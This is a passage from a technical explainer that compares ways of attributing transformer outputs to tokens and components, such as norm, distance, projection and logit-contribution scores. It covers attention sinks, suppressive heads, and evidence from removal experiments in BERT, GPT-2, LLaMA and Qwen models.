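The direction w is y itself for the projection score and the readout direction u_t for a logit contribution. Apart from scaling, two additive scores can therefore differ only because they use different directions. When y · w isn't zero, dividing the scores by it turns them into shares that add up to 1.

This also gives a signed, additive version of the Manhattan score. Let w contain only the signs of the total's coordinates, with zero where the total is zero. The dot product y · w is then the Manhattan length of y, so the shares are

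c_j = (z_j · sign(y)) / ‖y‖₁

In the running example, sign(y) is (1, 1) and the Manhattan length is 7. The shares are 7/7, −4/7 and 4/7, or 1, −0.57 and 0.57. Merging z_1 and z_2 gives 3/7, or 0.43, which is the sum of their separate shares. The numerators match ALTI's raw scores except for z_1, where ALTI subtracts the overshoot twice and gets 1 instead of 7.

The sign-vector score keeps some of Manhattan distance's resistance to outliers. In the earlier example with the total (1, 1, 1, 1, 20), the part that supplies the four small coordinates gets 4/24, or 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under the projection score. But the score is an algebraic result, not an established method, and Ferrando and colleagues tested only their clipped distances.

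The sign-vector score also has a weakness that the projection score doesn't share. When an entry of the total crosses zero, the direction for that coordinate jumps from 1 to −1, even if the total is long. Suppose z_3 is (2, −1.9) and the total is (3, 0.1). The sign-vector score of z_3 is 0.03. Changing z_3 to (2, −2.1) makes the total (3, −0.1), and the score jumps to 1.32. The projection score changes only from 0.64 to 0.69, because it gives very little weight to a coordinate where the total is close to zero. A vector with thousands of coordinates may have many entries close to zero, though their effects could partly average out.

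### The scores compared

The table shows which of the four properties from the beginning each score has. "Adds up" means the scores sum to a fixed total without being rescaled by their own sum.

| Score | Can be negative | Adds up | Respects merging | Stable when the total is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm score | No | No | No | Yes |
| Raw distance score | Yes | Only without overshoot | No | Yes |
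| Distance score after clipping | No | No | No | No, and sometimes undefined |
| Projection score | Yes | Yes, to 1 | Yes | No |
| Sign-vector score | Yes | Yes, to 1 | Yes | No |
| Logit contribution | Yes | Yes, to the logit | Yes | Yes, if the readout direction stays fixed |

The logit contribution can have all four properties because it doesn't give the whole sum a fixed score of 1. Dividing it by a net total close to zero makes it unstable.

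### When almost everything cancels

When z_3 is (−1, −1.9), the total is (0, 0.1). z_1 adds 37 to the squared length if it arrives first and subtracts 36.8 if it arrives last. These values average 0.1, and dividing by the total's squared length, 0.01, gives a projection score of 10. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that when a portfolio's variance is exactly zero, every asset's Shapley value is zero, however risky the assets are separately. So when vectors cancel completely, even the undivided values don't distinguish long vectors from short ones. In such a case, reporting the length of the total and the added-first and removed-last values is more informative than reporting any single share.

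Cunningham and Muça Cirone provide some evidence on how close real heads come to this. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the vector from the sink token has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the vectors from other tokens, which have cosines of about 0.2 with one another. If α is the attention weight on the sink, a head's output is approximately a mixture of the sink's full-weight vector ṽ_1 and an average of the other tokens' vectors. They model its squared length as

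‖o‖² ≈ α²‖ṽ_1‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where κ is the length of that average and γ is its dot product with the sink's vector. Because γ is negative, the output is shortest at some weight below 1, where the sink and the other tokens partly cancel. Earlier accounts assumed that the output would keep shrinking until the sink had all the attention.

These average cosines allow only moderate cancellation. If the other tokens' vectors have similar lengths and roughly equal weights, their average has a cosine of about −0.45 with the sink's vector. No weighted average of the two can then be shorter than about half the length of the shorter one. Projection scores within a head would still grow noticeably, because halving the output's length divides the denominator by four. But the output can be close to zero only if the sink's vector or the average of the others is already short, or if the head's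 vectors are much more strongly opposed than these averages.

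## Why tokens and heads change rank with the score

### The sink token

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token of a text, called the sink token, receives 71 per cent of the attention on average. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared this figure with the token's average across-head projection score on web text, which is 0.142. The sink token therefore matters more than all the other tokens together when scored by attention weight, but supplies about a seventh of the attention output when scored by projection.

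The two averages are calculated slightly differently. The researchers average the attention weights over a layer's heads, because each head's weights sum to 1, but they add up the projection scores, which sum to 1 only over the whole layer. Both results are shares of a layer, but the attention average counts every head equally, while the projection score gives more weight to heads that write long vectors. Some of the fivefold gap may therefore come from heads that attend almost only to the sink and write very little.

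They also report a version in which they multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector:

| Average for the first token | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-3B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Weight times length | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Projection score | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The table's columns for the 3B and 8B models are identical, which is unlikely and suggests a copying error. The accompanying text attributes the figures to the 8B model. It also says that the projection score lowers the sink's share further than length weighting does, but in the 1B model the share is higher under the projection score (0.243) than under length weighting (0.147).

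The second oddity is possible, since z_1 in the running example has a norm score of 0.43 and a projection score of 0.88. The middle row may not contain shares, because the paper defines its values as weight times length and doesn't mention dividing by the sum of the lengths. If the researchers didn't divide, we can't compare that row with the other two.

The sink's vector is short, so its norm score is low relative to its attention weight. It also tends to point away from the other tokens' vectors. An invented example shows the effect of this direction. A head attends to the sink and to many other tokens with equal weights. The other tokens' full-weight vectors have length 1, and the sink's has length 0.1. The cosines are the averages measured in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which are −0.2 between the sink and each other token and 0.2 between pairs of other tokens.

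| Attention weight on the sink | Norm score of the sink | Projection score of the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

At a weight of 0.5, the sink appears to contribute almost nothing by the norm score. Its projection score is negative because the other tokens determine the output's direction, and the sink's vector points against it. At 0.9, the other tokens contribute so little that the output is mostly the sink's vector. The sink's projection score is then 0.97, although its vector opposes every other token's vector exactly as much as before.

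The sink's score changes sign at a weight of two thirds, where the squared length of its summand equals the size of its negative dot product with the rest of the sum. The sink can therefore oppose the other tokens without opposing the total, which is how Cunningham and Muça Cirone can describe it as suppressing information while reporting a positive average score for it.

The share of the projection score's variance that each factor explains also differs greatly between the first token and later ones:

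| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Relative norm | 3% | 0% |
| Cosine with the output | 52% | 3% |
| Attention weight and relative norm | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight and cosine | 61% | 83% |
| Relative norm and cosine | 73% | 2% |

We can learn very little about the first token's contribution from its attention weight alone. Cunningham and Muça Cirone overstate this when they conclude that the contribution is independent of the attention score. In the invented head, raising the sink's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the cosine between its vector and the output from −0.24 to 0.87, so the cosine already reflects much of the weight's effect. The weight should affect the cosine less in their regression, which uses the combined output of all heads, because one head changes the direction of that output less.

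Including the sink, which is the first token, can reverse which of two scores looks more concentrated. The researchers measured concentration with entropy, using the absolute values of the projection scores. If they used natural logarithms, attention in the 8B model is as concentrated as if about 3 tokens shared it equally, and the projection scores as if about 6 did. Without the first token, the numbers are about 14 and 10, so projection is more concentrated than attention.

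To test whether the sink's vector affects predictions, Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled it down in layers 2 to 30 on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose steadily as the vector shrank. The vector therefore matters despite being short, but the experiment doesn't show whether it matters because of its opposition to the other tokens. A beginning-of-text token can't attend to anything after it, so its value vector is the same for every text. Later layers may have learned to rely on this constant vector as they would on a bias.

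As further evidence of opposition, the researchers report that when they remove the sink's vector from heads with short outputs, those outputs start to point in the same general direction as the other tokens' vectors. This result is almost guaranteed, because a head's output without the sink is a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors, and such a sum usually points somewhere among them.

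In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that the importance of the sink's vector depends on the prompt. They gave Qwen3-4B a few labelled sentences, asked it to label a new one, and set the value vector of the sink, at the first position, to zero in layers 21 to 29. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. When no label in the prompt appeared twice, the heads that look up labels attended mostly to the sink, and zeroing its vector lowered the margin by 0.33 nats. When labels repeated, zeroing it had no measurable effect.

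### Heads that lower the answer's logit

Some attention heads reduce a model's preference for the correct answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) reports two such heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The paper's test sentences name two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". On average, the model's logit for the correct name is 3.56 higher than for the other name.

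The researchers used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logit difference. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) greatly lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly raised it. All five heads attend to names, but the first three copy the name they attend to, while the other two write in the opposite direction. The researchers call these two heads negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

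The rank of such a head depends heavily on the score. Suppose z_2 in the running example is the output of one of these heads and the answer's readout direction is still (2, −1).

| Score | Value for z_2 | Rank among the three summands |
|---|---|---|
| Norm score | 0.36 | second |
| Distance score | 0 | last |
| Projection score | −0.44 | last |
| Logit contribution | −11 | last |
| Size of the logit contribution | 11 | joint first |

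The distance and projection scores put z_2 last because it opposes the total, not because it lowers the answer's logit. With a readout direction of (−1, 1), the three summands contribute −5, 6 and 0 to the logit, so z_1 lowers it but still has the highest projection score. A negative name mover should have a negative projection onto the stream if the stream already points strongly towards the name. That is plausible here, because the three copying heads sit in the same layers or earlier ones, but we can't infer it from the logit alone.

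A head that ranks last isn't necessarily harmful either. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

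The researchers then removed everything the head does except this behaviour, and 77 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head improves those predictions overall, but in the sentences about Mary and John it suppresses the correct name. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods can miss such heads if they are used to find only components with positive effects. Clipping creates this risk, as does listing contributions from the largest positive one down and stopping once they add up to most of the net total.

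In newer models, this kind of opposition can involve many heads. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified heads they call readers, which find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. Other heads, which they call brakes, write against the most recent label. Replacing the outputs of 20 readers with their averages lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Doing the same to 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it. Doing the same to random sets of 20 and 24 heads changed it by only 0.02 and 0.22 nats.

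The brakes have the larger effect in this test, but a list of positive contributors would leave them out. They also counter the readers' bias toward recent examples. Without them, the model tends to predict whichever label came last.

Ranking heads by their individual effects would make both groups look unimportant. No single head in Qwen3-4B changed the margin by more than 0.14 nats. In Llama-3.2-3B, 271 of the 288 heads tested changed it by at most 0.03 nats, but replacing 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats.

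Gao and Gao also split the margin in Qwen3-4B exactly into logit contributions. Of an average margin of 0.68, attention in layers 30 to 35 contributes 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributes 0.14, and the late feed-forward blocks contribute −0.11. Most of the readers are in layers 21 to 29, so they rank low by this score. But replacing the outputs of 20 readers with those from a paired prompt, in which a sentence belonged to the other class, produced about 60 per cent of the difference between the two prompts. The readers collect the labels, but later components turn much of what they collect into logits, and the score attributes that contribution to the later components.

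These layer totals are net figures. The brakes are spread over layers 22 to 34, so both groups of layers contain heads with opposing contributions. The 0.66 is what remains after some of those contributions cancel, and individual heads can rank quite differently from their group.

A negative contribution can also be what the user wants. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers while forbidding the most natural one, such as the capital of France without the word "Paris". The following figures are last-layer contributions to the forbidden word's logit, on prompts where the model would have given that word a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban.

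| Outcome | Attention | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 |
| Model used the word (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 |

Attention ranks below the feed-forward block by both signed value and size, but only attention pushes in the direction the instruction requires. The difference between obeying and failing is 2.77 logits in the feed-forward block and 0.40 in attention.

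The feed-forward figures are harder to interpret than they look, because a contribution to a raw logit can include a shift shared by all tokens' logits. The −1.18 is again the sum over all the heads in the layer, some of which may contribute positively to the word.

### Heads that the patching circuit leaves out

Ferrando and Voita tested Information Flow Routes in GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentences with two names. They counted a head as active if at least one of its vectors scored above 0.03. Most of the active heads were already in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Several others were active in almost every sentence but missing from that circuit.

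The extra heads seem to do work that isn't specific to this task. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted each head's activity on sentences with three different names, the extra heads disappeared from the results. They found that previous-token heads, which pass on information from the token just before, were also important for both kinds of sentence, even though these heads belong to the patching circuit.

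Patching replaces a head's output on one sentence with its output on another, so it measures the effect of the difference between the two vectors. If a head writes (5, 1) for both sentences, the difference is zero and patching has no effect. Information Flow Routes instead scores the whole vector (5, 1), which may be a large part of the stream.

The circuit found by patching therefore depends on the sentence chosen for comparison. Ferrando and Voita show this with a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had used comparison sentences whose starting year ended in 01. When Ferrando and Voita did the same, the heads that matter for the original task kept nearly the same importance, so subtracting one set of importance scores from the other would hide them. When the starting year ended in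 00 instead, the heads associated with choosing a larger number became less important. Ferrando and Voita argue that a year ending in 01 still requires the model to compare numbers, since it has to rule out 00.

This is a fair criticism of relying on one comparison sentence, but it doesn't show that the generic heads are necessary. Ferrando and Voita scored the vectors but didn't remove any of the extra heads. A head that writes the same long vector on every sentence would get a high score whether or not later layers use that vector.

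Undivided feed-forward blocks also score high partly because fewer summands share the total. Scores add up to 1 at every step, but the feed-forward step has only two summands, the block's output and the stream it joins. At the fifteenth token, the attention step in GPT-2 small has 181, made up of 12 × 15 vectors from the heads plus the residual vector. Suppose the feed-forward block scores 0.30 at its step and the attention heads together score 0.30 at theirs. The 12 heads then average 0.025 each, which is already below the threshold of 0.03.

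Ferrando and Voita suggest that analysts could use separate thresholds for heads and feed-forward blocks, though they didn't try this. Separate thresholds would keep more heads in the graph but wouldn't put the two kinds of component on a common scale. Comparing heads only with other heads avoids this problem. In Llama 2 7B, almost all previous-token heads are by far the most important heads in their layers on ordinary web text. Even this ranking depends on the text, because the heads that matter most for addition score among the lowest on web text.

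### Adding the residual vector to the total

Two methods can also disagree because they measure shares of different totals. Suppose the three summands in the running example add up to an attention block's output, (3, 4). The block adds this output to the residual vector (−9, 2), so the stream becomes (−6, 6).

| Summand | Projection score, attention output | Projection score, stream | Distance score, attention output | Distance score, stream |
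|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 = (6, 1) | 0.88 | −0.42 | 0.20 | 0 |
| z_2 = (−5, 1) | −0.44 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 |
| z_3 = (2, 2) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Residual vector (−9, 2) | not included | 0.92 | not included | 0.45 |

The projection scores of z_1 and z_2 change sign, and the order of the three attention summands reverses. Under the distance score, z_3 falls from 0.80 to zero, and z_2 goes from having no share of the attention output to having the largest share of the stream. Only the norm score keeps the three summands in the same order, because adding a fourth length to the denominator reduces all their shares by the same factor.

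If o is the attention output and r is the residual vector, the numerator of the projection score becomes

z_j · (o + r) = z_j · o + z_j · r

For z_1 the two terms are 22 and −52, and for z_2 they are −11 and 47. In both cases the second term, from the residual vector, is larger in magnitude. This term can dominate when the residual vector is much longer than the attention output, as it often is. The score then depends mainly on whether a summand strengthens or erases what was already in the stream. Without the residual vector, the score depends on whether the summand aligns with the rest of the attention output. Both are reasonable to measure, but they can rank summands differently.

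ALTI includes the residual vector in the total and contribution weights leave it out, so if the two rank a pair of tokens differently, the cause could be the formula, the total or both. To compare the formulas, an analyst has to apply them to the same total. The measurements showing that the sink's vector opposes the vectors from other tokens also don't establish whether it opposes the residual vector.

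Logit contributions avoid this problem as long as the readout direction stays the same. With the direction (2, −1), the three summands contribute 11, −11 and 2, both before and after we include the residual vector. The residual vector contributes −20, so the logit falls from 2 to −18, and each summand's share of the logit would change sign.

Ferrando and Voita's results for Llama 2 7B include an extreme case of a dominant residual vector. At the first full stop in a text, all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks score close to zero in every layer except the first and last few. This position plays much the same role for later tokens as the beginning-of-text token. A massive activation probably explains the low scores, because it would make the residual vector so long that nothing added to it could change it much. If the heads at that position were scored by projection onto the attention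 output alone, their scores would still add up to 1, and an analyst could rank them as usual.

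## Which score predicts the effect of removing a summand

Nobody knows the true share of each summand, so researchers can't check a score against the true shares. They can instead remove the tokens or components that the score ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If the score is good, the change should be large.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI in 2022 with two standard measures. Write f(x) for the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and r_k for the k per cent of tokens that the score ranks highest. Then

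comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r_k)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r_k alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the top tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so lower is better. Suppose a model calls a review negative with probability 0.95. If deleting the top 10 per cent of tokens lowers this to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40. If keeping only those tokens lowers it to 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05.

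Ferrando and colleagues' printed formula adds the five differences for k = 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 and divides by six. Deleting 0 per cent of the tokens changes nothing, so comprehensiveness can't exceed 4/6, or 0.67, by this formula.

Both measures depend only on how a score ranks the tokens, so a good result can't show that a token's share was 0.80 rather than 0.55.

Removal can also miss tokens that matter. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either word may change little, because the other is enough for the model to make the same prediction. Deletion produces odd text, and some of the drop in probability may come from the oddness. If a word opposes the predicted class, deleting it raises the probability, so a score that ranks tokens by the size of their influence, whatever its sign, will do worse on comprehensiveness when it includes such words.

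ALTI's raw score is a kind of removal effect, but only within a single sum. Deleting a token and rerunning the model also changes later attention weights, so testing the score against the effect of deletion isn't circular.

### From norms to distances in BERT-type models

Ferrando and colleagues compared norms with Euclidean and Manhattan versions of their distance score. In each case they multiplied the layers' score matrices to get one score per input token. The models, from 2018 and 2019, classified film reviews as positive or negative. SST-2 consists of short sentences and IMDB of whole reviews. The comprehensiveness results were:

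| Model and dataset | Norms | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.308 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |

Sufficiency also improved. For BERT on SST-2, it fell from 0.180 with norms to 0.045 with Euclidean distance and 0.044 with Manhattan distance. For comparison, the best gradient-based method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.223 on that dataset.

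On BERT, about 90 per cent of the improvement in comprehensiveness comes from replacing norms with Euclidean distances. On RoBERTa, that step accounts for only 61 per cent on SST-2 and 53 per cent on IMDB, so using Manhattan distance matters much more there.

The distance score treats direction differently from the norm score, and it also adds clipping. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test the distance score without clipping, so their experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

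Some of the gain may arise because the distance score gives other tokens less weight, even when no summands oppose each other. Suppose a position's own vector has length 10, and the vectors it receives from other tokens sum to a perpendicular vector of length 3. The norm score gives the other tokens 3/13, or 23 per cent. The Euclidean distance score gives them 6 per cent, because a short perpendicular vector barely lengthens the total. If this happens in all twelve layers, the share that stays at the position throughout is 4 per cent under the norm score and 50 per cent under the distance score. The norm score would then mix the input tokens much more, which could make its final ranking worse.

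### Predicting the effect of one missing word

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, tested whether scores predict the effect of removing single words. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The pictures of Martha ... not disgust Anne", where it had to choose between "do" and "does". They blanked out each input token in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct choice fell. They then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and each score, again combined across layers:

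| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms, attention alone | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, attention and residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, attention, residual and layer normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Distance score (ALTI) | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

ALTI's total includes the residual vector and layer normalisation, so the closest match is the norm score that includes both. ALTI's distance score does much better than that version. But norms for attention alone do about as well as ALTI, slightly better on the pre-trained model and slightly worse on the fine-tuned one. Ferrando and colleagues used norms that included both, the weakest version of the norm score here, so their large gain might have been smaller against norms for attention alone.

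Value Zeroing is Mohebbi and colleagues' own method. It sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs. It requires an extra calculation for every token removed, and it resembles the effect being predicted more closely than the other scores do.

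Even so, its best correlation is only 0.31. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) criticises this experiment for multiplying scores across layers and using too simple a measure. The tests also involve only choosing between two word forms, and one or two words usually determine the answer.

Mohebbi and colleagues also compared the scores layer by layer, without multiplying them. For each layer, they measured how much of the score went to the word that determines the answer, such as "pictures", and correlated this with how easily a small classifier could read "singular" or "plural" from the vector at the gap. On pre-trained BERT, the correlation was 0.52 for norms of attention alone and −0.01 for distance scores. This comparison doesn't test removal. The classifier does better in deeper layers, so the correlation largely reflects whether a score also rises with depth.

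### Keeping the vectors until the end

ALTI reduces every vector in a layer to a share before moving to the next layer, so it loses the vectors' directions. DecompX, a method from Modarressi and colleagues, keeps them. It splits the vector at each position into one part per input token and carries all the parts through every layer and then through the classifier. This gives each input token a signed contribution to the logit of each class, and the contributions add up to that logit.

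DecompX has to approximate the feed-forward blocks because their activation function isn't linear. For each neuron, it replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. The parts still add up to the right output, but they may not reflect the effect of removing one. Suppose two tokens contribute 4 and −5 to the input of a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The total input is −1, so the output is zero and the line is flat. Both tokens get zero credit, although removing the second would make the neuron output 4.

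Modarressi and colleagues masked increasing fractions of the top-ranked tokens in text given to fine-tuned BERT models. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. GlobEnc is an earlier method that multiplies norm scores across layers.

| Dataset | GlobEnc | GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.307 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.627 |
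| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.498 | 0.533 | 0.515 | 0.703 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.355 | 0.453 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.401 | 0.406 | 0.469 | 0.612 |

DecompX clearly outperforms the other methods on every dataset. It also finds small sets of tokens that are nearly enough to preserve the model's accuracy. On SST-2, keeping only the 10 per cent of tokens it scored highest lowered accuracy by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89 per cent, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method.

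The comparison between norms and distances is less clear. ALTI beats GlobEnc by a wide margin on SST-2, but by less than 0.02 on MNLI and QNLI, which use pairs of sentences. When GlobEnc includes the feed-forward blocks, it beats ALTI on MNLI and almost matches it on QNLI. The advantage of distances over norms therefore depends on the task, and can be smaller than the effect of including another part of the layer.

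Unlike ALTI, DecompX has signed scores, includes the feed-forward blocks, carries vectors between layers and computes its scores for a specific class. The last difference gives it an advantage in this test, since it can avoid masking words that oppose the predicted class. Leaving out the classifier lowered performance more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the biases. But without the classifier, DecompX had to score each token by the length of its final vector, so it lost both the sign and the class.

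In one comparison, they scored tokens by vector length in both DecompX and GlobEnc, so the main difference was whether the method carried vectors or shares between layers. Carrying vectors gave clearly better results. Some of the weakness of norms in earlier tests may therefore come from multiplying shares across layers rather than from using length.

### Checking scores against grammar

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ALTI-Logit, which combines logit contributions with distance scores, with two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treats a logit as credit and passes it backwards through the network. At each linear step, it divides a neuron's credit among that neuron's inputs in proportion to their signed contributions. The newer form, AttnLRP, also gives credit to the attention weights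 and traces it back to the queries and keys that produced them. ALTI-Logit and the older form of LRP treat those weights as fixed.

The researchers didn't remove anything. They asked each method to explain why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb, then checked how highly it ranked the verb's subject. A subject ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 1/2, and so on. The averages were:

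| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

ALTI-Logit is best on both GPT-2 models, and AttnLRP is best on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal. They show examples from Llama-3.2-1B in which ALTI-Logit gives high scores to the beginning-of-text token as well as to the subject. If that token ranked first, a subject in second place would count half as much as one in first. This can explain at most part of the gap, because when a subject in either of the top two places counts as a success, ALTI-Logit succeeds 69 per cent of the time and AttnLRP 88 per cent.

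They also correct the original tests of ALTI-Logit, which used the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. The earlier result for GPT-2 small was about 0.60, compared with 0.81 here.

Another of their measures tests the signs of the scores. It counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and its score is positive, or if it is outside the subject and its score is zero or negative. Random scores get about half the tokens right, while ALTI-Logit gets 33 per cent on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong. That seems reasonable, since words outside the subject can also support the correct verb form.

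### Adding direction in decoder models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran removal tests on four decoder models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Instead of deleting words, they set tokens' value vectors to zero inside the attention heads. They did this layer by layer, so each removal affected everything that followed. They ranked the vectors in four ways:

- by attention weight
- by attention weight times vector length
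- by the same product divided by the length of the layer's attention output
- by the absolute value of the across-head projection score

They averaged each score over all later positions, removed increasing fractions of the summands from the top or bottom of the ranking, and measured the rise in perplexity. On grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), the projection score did best on all four models and at every removal rate. Attention weights did worst. Multiplying them by length helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and adding direction helped most. The order of the scores was much the same on educational web text (FineWeb-Edu).

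Dividing by the output's length changes only how much each position counts in the average. The last two rankings differ only in the size of the cosine with the output, so comparing them involves no clipping and isolates the effect of direction much better than ALTI's tests did.

But the researchers ranked vectors by absolute value, so a vector that opposes the output ranks as high as one that supports it equally strongly. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to rank vectors lower when they are nearly perpendicular to the output, but not that the sign of a score helps predict the effect of removal.

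They also removed the lowest-ranked vectors in LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on tasks such as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. They could remove more vectors before accuracy fell when they ranked them by the projection score. The results are graphed without exact values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

The main tests never remove sink tokens, and this choice affects which score performs better. In a separate test that allowed it, deleting the vectors with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the highest projection scores did more gradual damage. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat the collapse as a fault in the attention weights, because sinks carry little content. But a ranking's comprehensiveness is higher when removing its top vectors does more damage,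 so attention weights perform better by that measure.

Qwen3-8B has the opposite problem. It relies on several sinks, and most of the scores rank some of them low, so removing the lowest-ranked vectors harms the model early. A token can be necessary to the model even if it contributes little to the attention output.

Ranking vectors across all layers together instead of within each layer also narrows the projection score's advantage. Results then become unstable for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, though the projection score still does best in most conditions.

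None of these removal studies compares a distance score with a projection score on the same summands and the same total. Both have predicted the effect of removal better than norm scores, but in different models, with different kinds of removal and against different versions of the norm score. These results therefore can't show which of the two is better.

### Removing components by logit contribution

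Oskin tested whether the sign of a contribution matters, although he used logit contributions instead of projections onto the attention output. In his main 12-layer model, he zeroed the outputs of selected neurons and attention channels at the position where the model makes its prediction, then let the model recompute. Removing 128 of the highest-ranked components changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5 per cent.

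A large enough disturbance will lower almost any logit, so Oskin also measured specificity, which is the drop in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in all other logits.

| Components ranked by | 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Size of contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Size of activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

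The signed ranking is the most specific in every column. Ranking by size also selects components that push the logit down, and removing those can raise it. The test measures the drop in one particular logit, so it suits the signed ranking. Still, the result wasn't guaranteed, because removing a component also changes how later components behave.

Oskin found less reason to look for important components among the negative contributions. He used pairs of positions with the same last four tokens. Removing eight of the components that most supported the winning token changed the prediction in 30 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Removing eight that most opposed the losing token let it win in only 8 to 26 per cent of pairs, and he reports that the same would happen for any other token.

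### Why removal costs less than predicted

Because logit contributions add up exactly, they also predict the size of the drop. If the removed components contributed 10 logits and nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 10. In Oskin's main model, the logit fell by 42 per cent of the predicted amount when he removed four components, 50 per cent for 16 and 47 per cent for 64. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute different outputs once the others are gone. Earlier researchers had reported the same kind of compensation and called it self-repair.

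The final normalisation may be a simpler cause of some of the shortfall. Removing components usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what is left. Suppose a logit of 12 loses a component that contributed 3, and the stream becomes 10 per cent shorter. The remaining 9 becomes 9 / 0.9 = 10, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no other component has changed its output. Oskin's percentages use the raw logit, so they include this effect as well as any compensation.

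He recognises the problem and recommends measuring the margin between the predicted token's logit and that of its highest-scoring alternative, which cancels any shift common to all logits. In his main model, the raw logit and the margin usually match on whether a removal helped or harmed the prediction, but in other models they differ in up to 45 per cent of cases.

### Which components are enough

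Oskin also removed components in order of their signed contribution until the prediction changed. This took a median of 13 components, counting only the predictions he could change this way. He then looked for small sets of components at the predicting position that were enough for the model to choose the same token when he set all the others there to zero. The smallest sets he found had a median of eight components, out of 46,080.

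These eight are generally not the eight with the largest contributions. The top eight by contribution reproduced the token in only 7 per cent of the 115 predictions, and eight random components never did. The high-ranking components are often in late layers and depend on earlier components for their input. If an analyst keeps a late neuron but removes whatever activates it, the neuron no longer writes the vector that gave it a high score.

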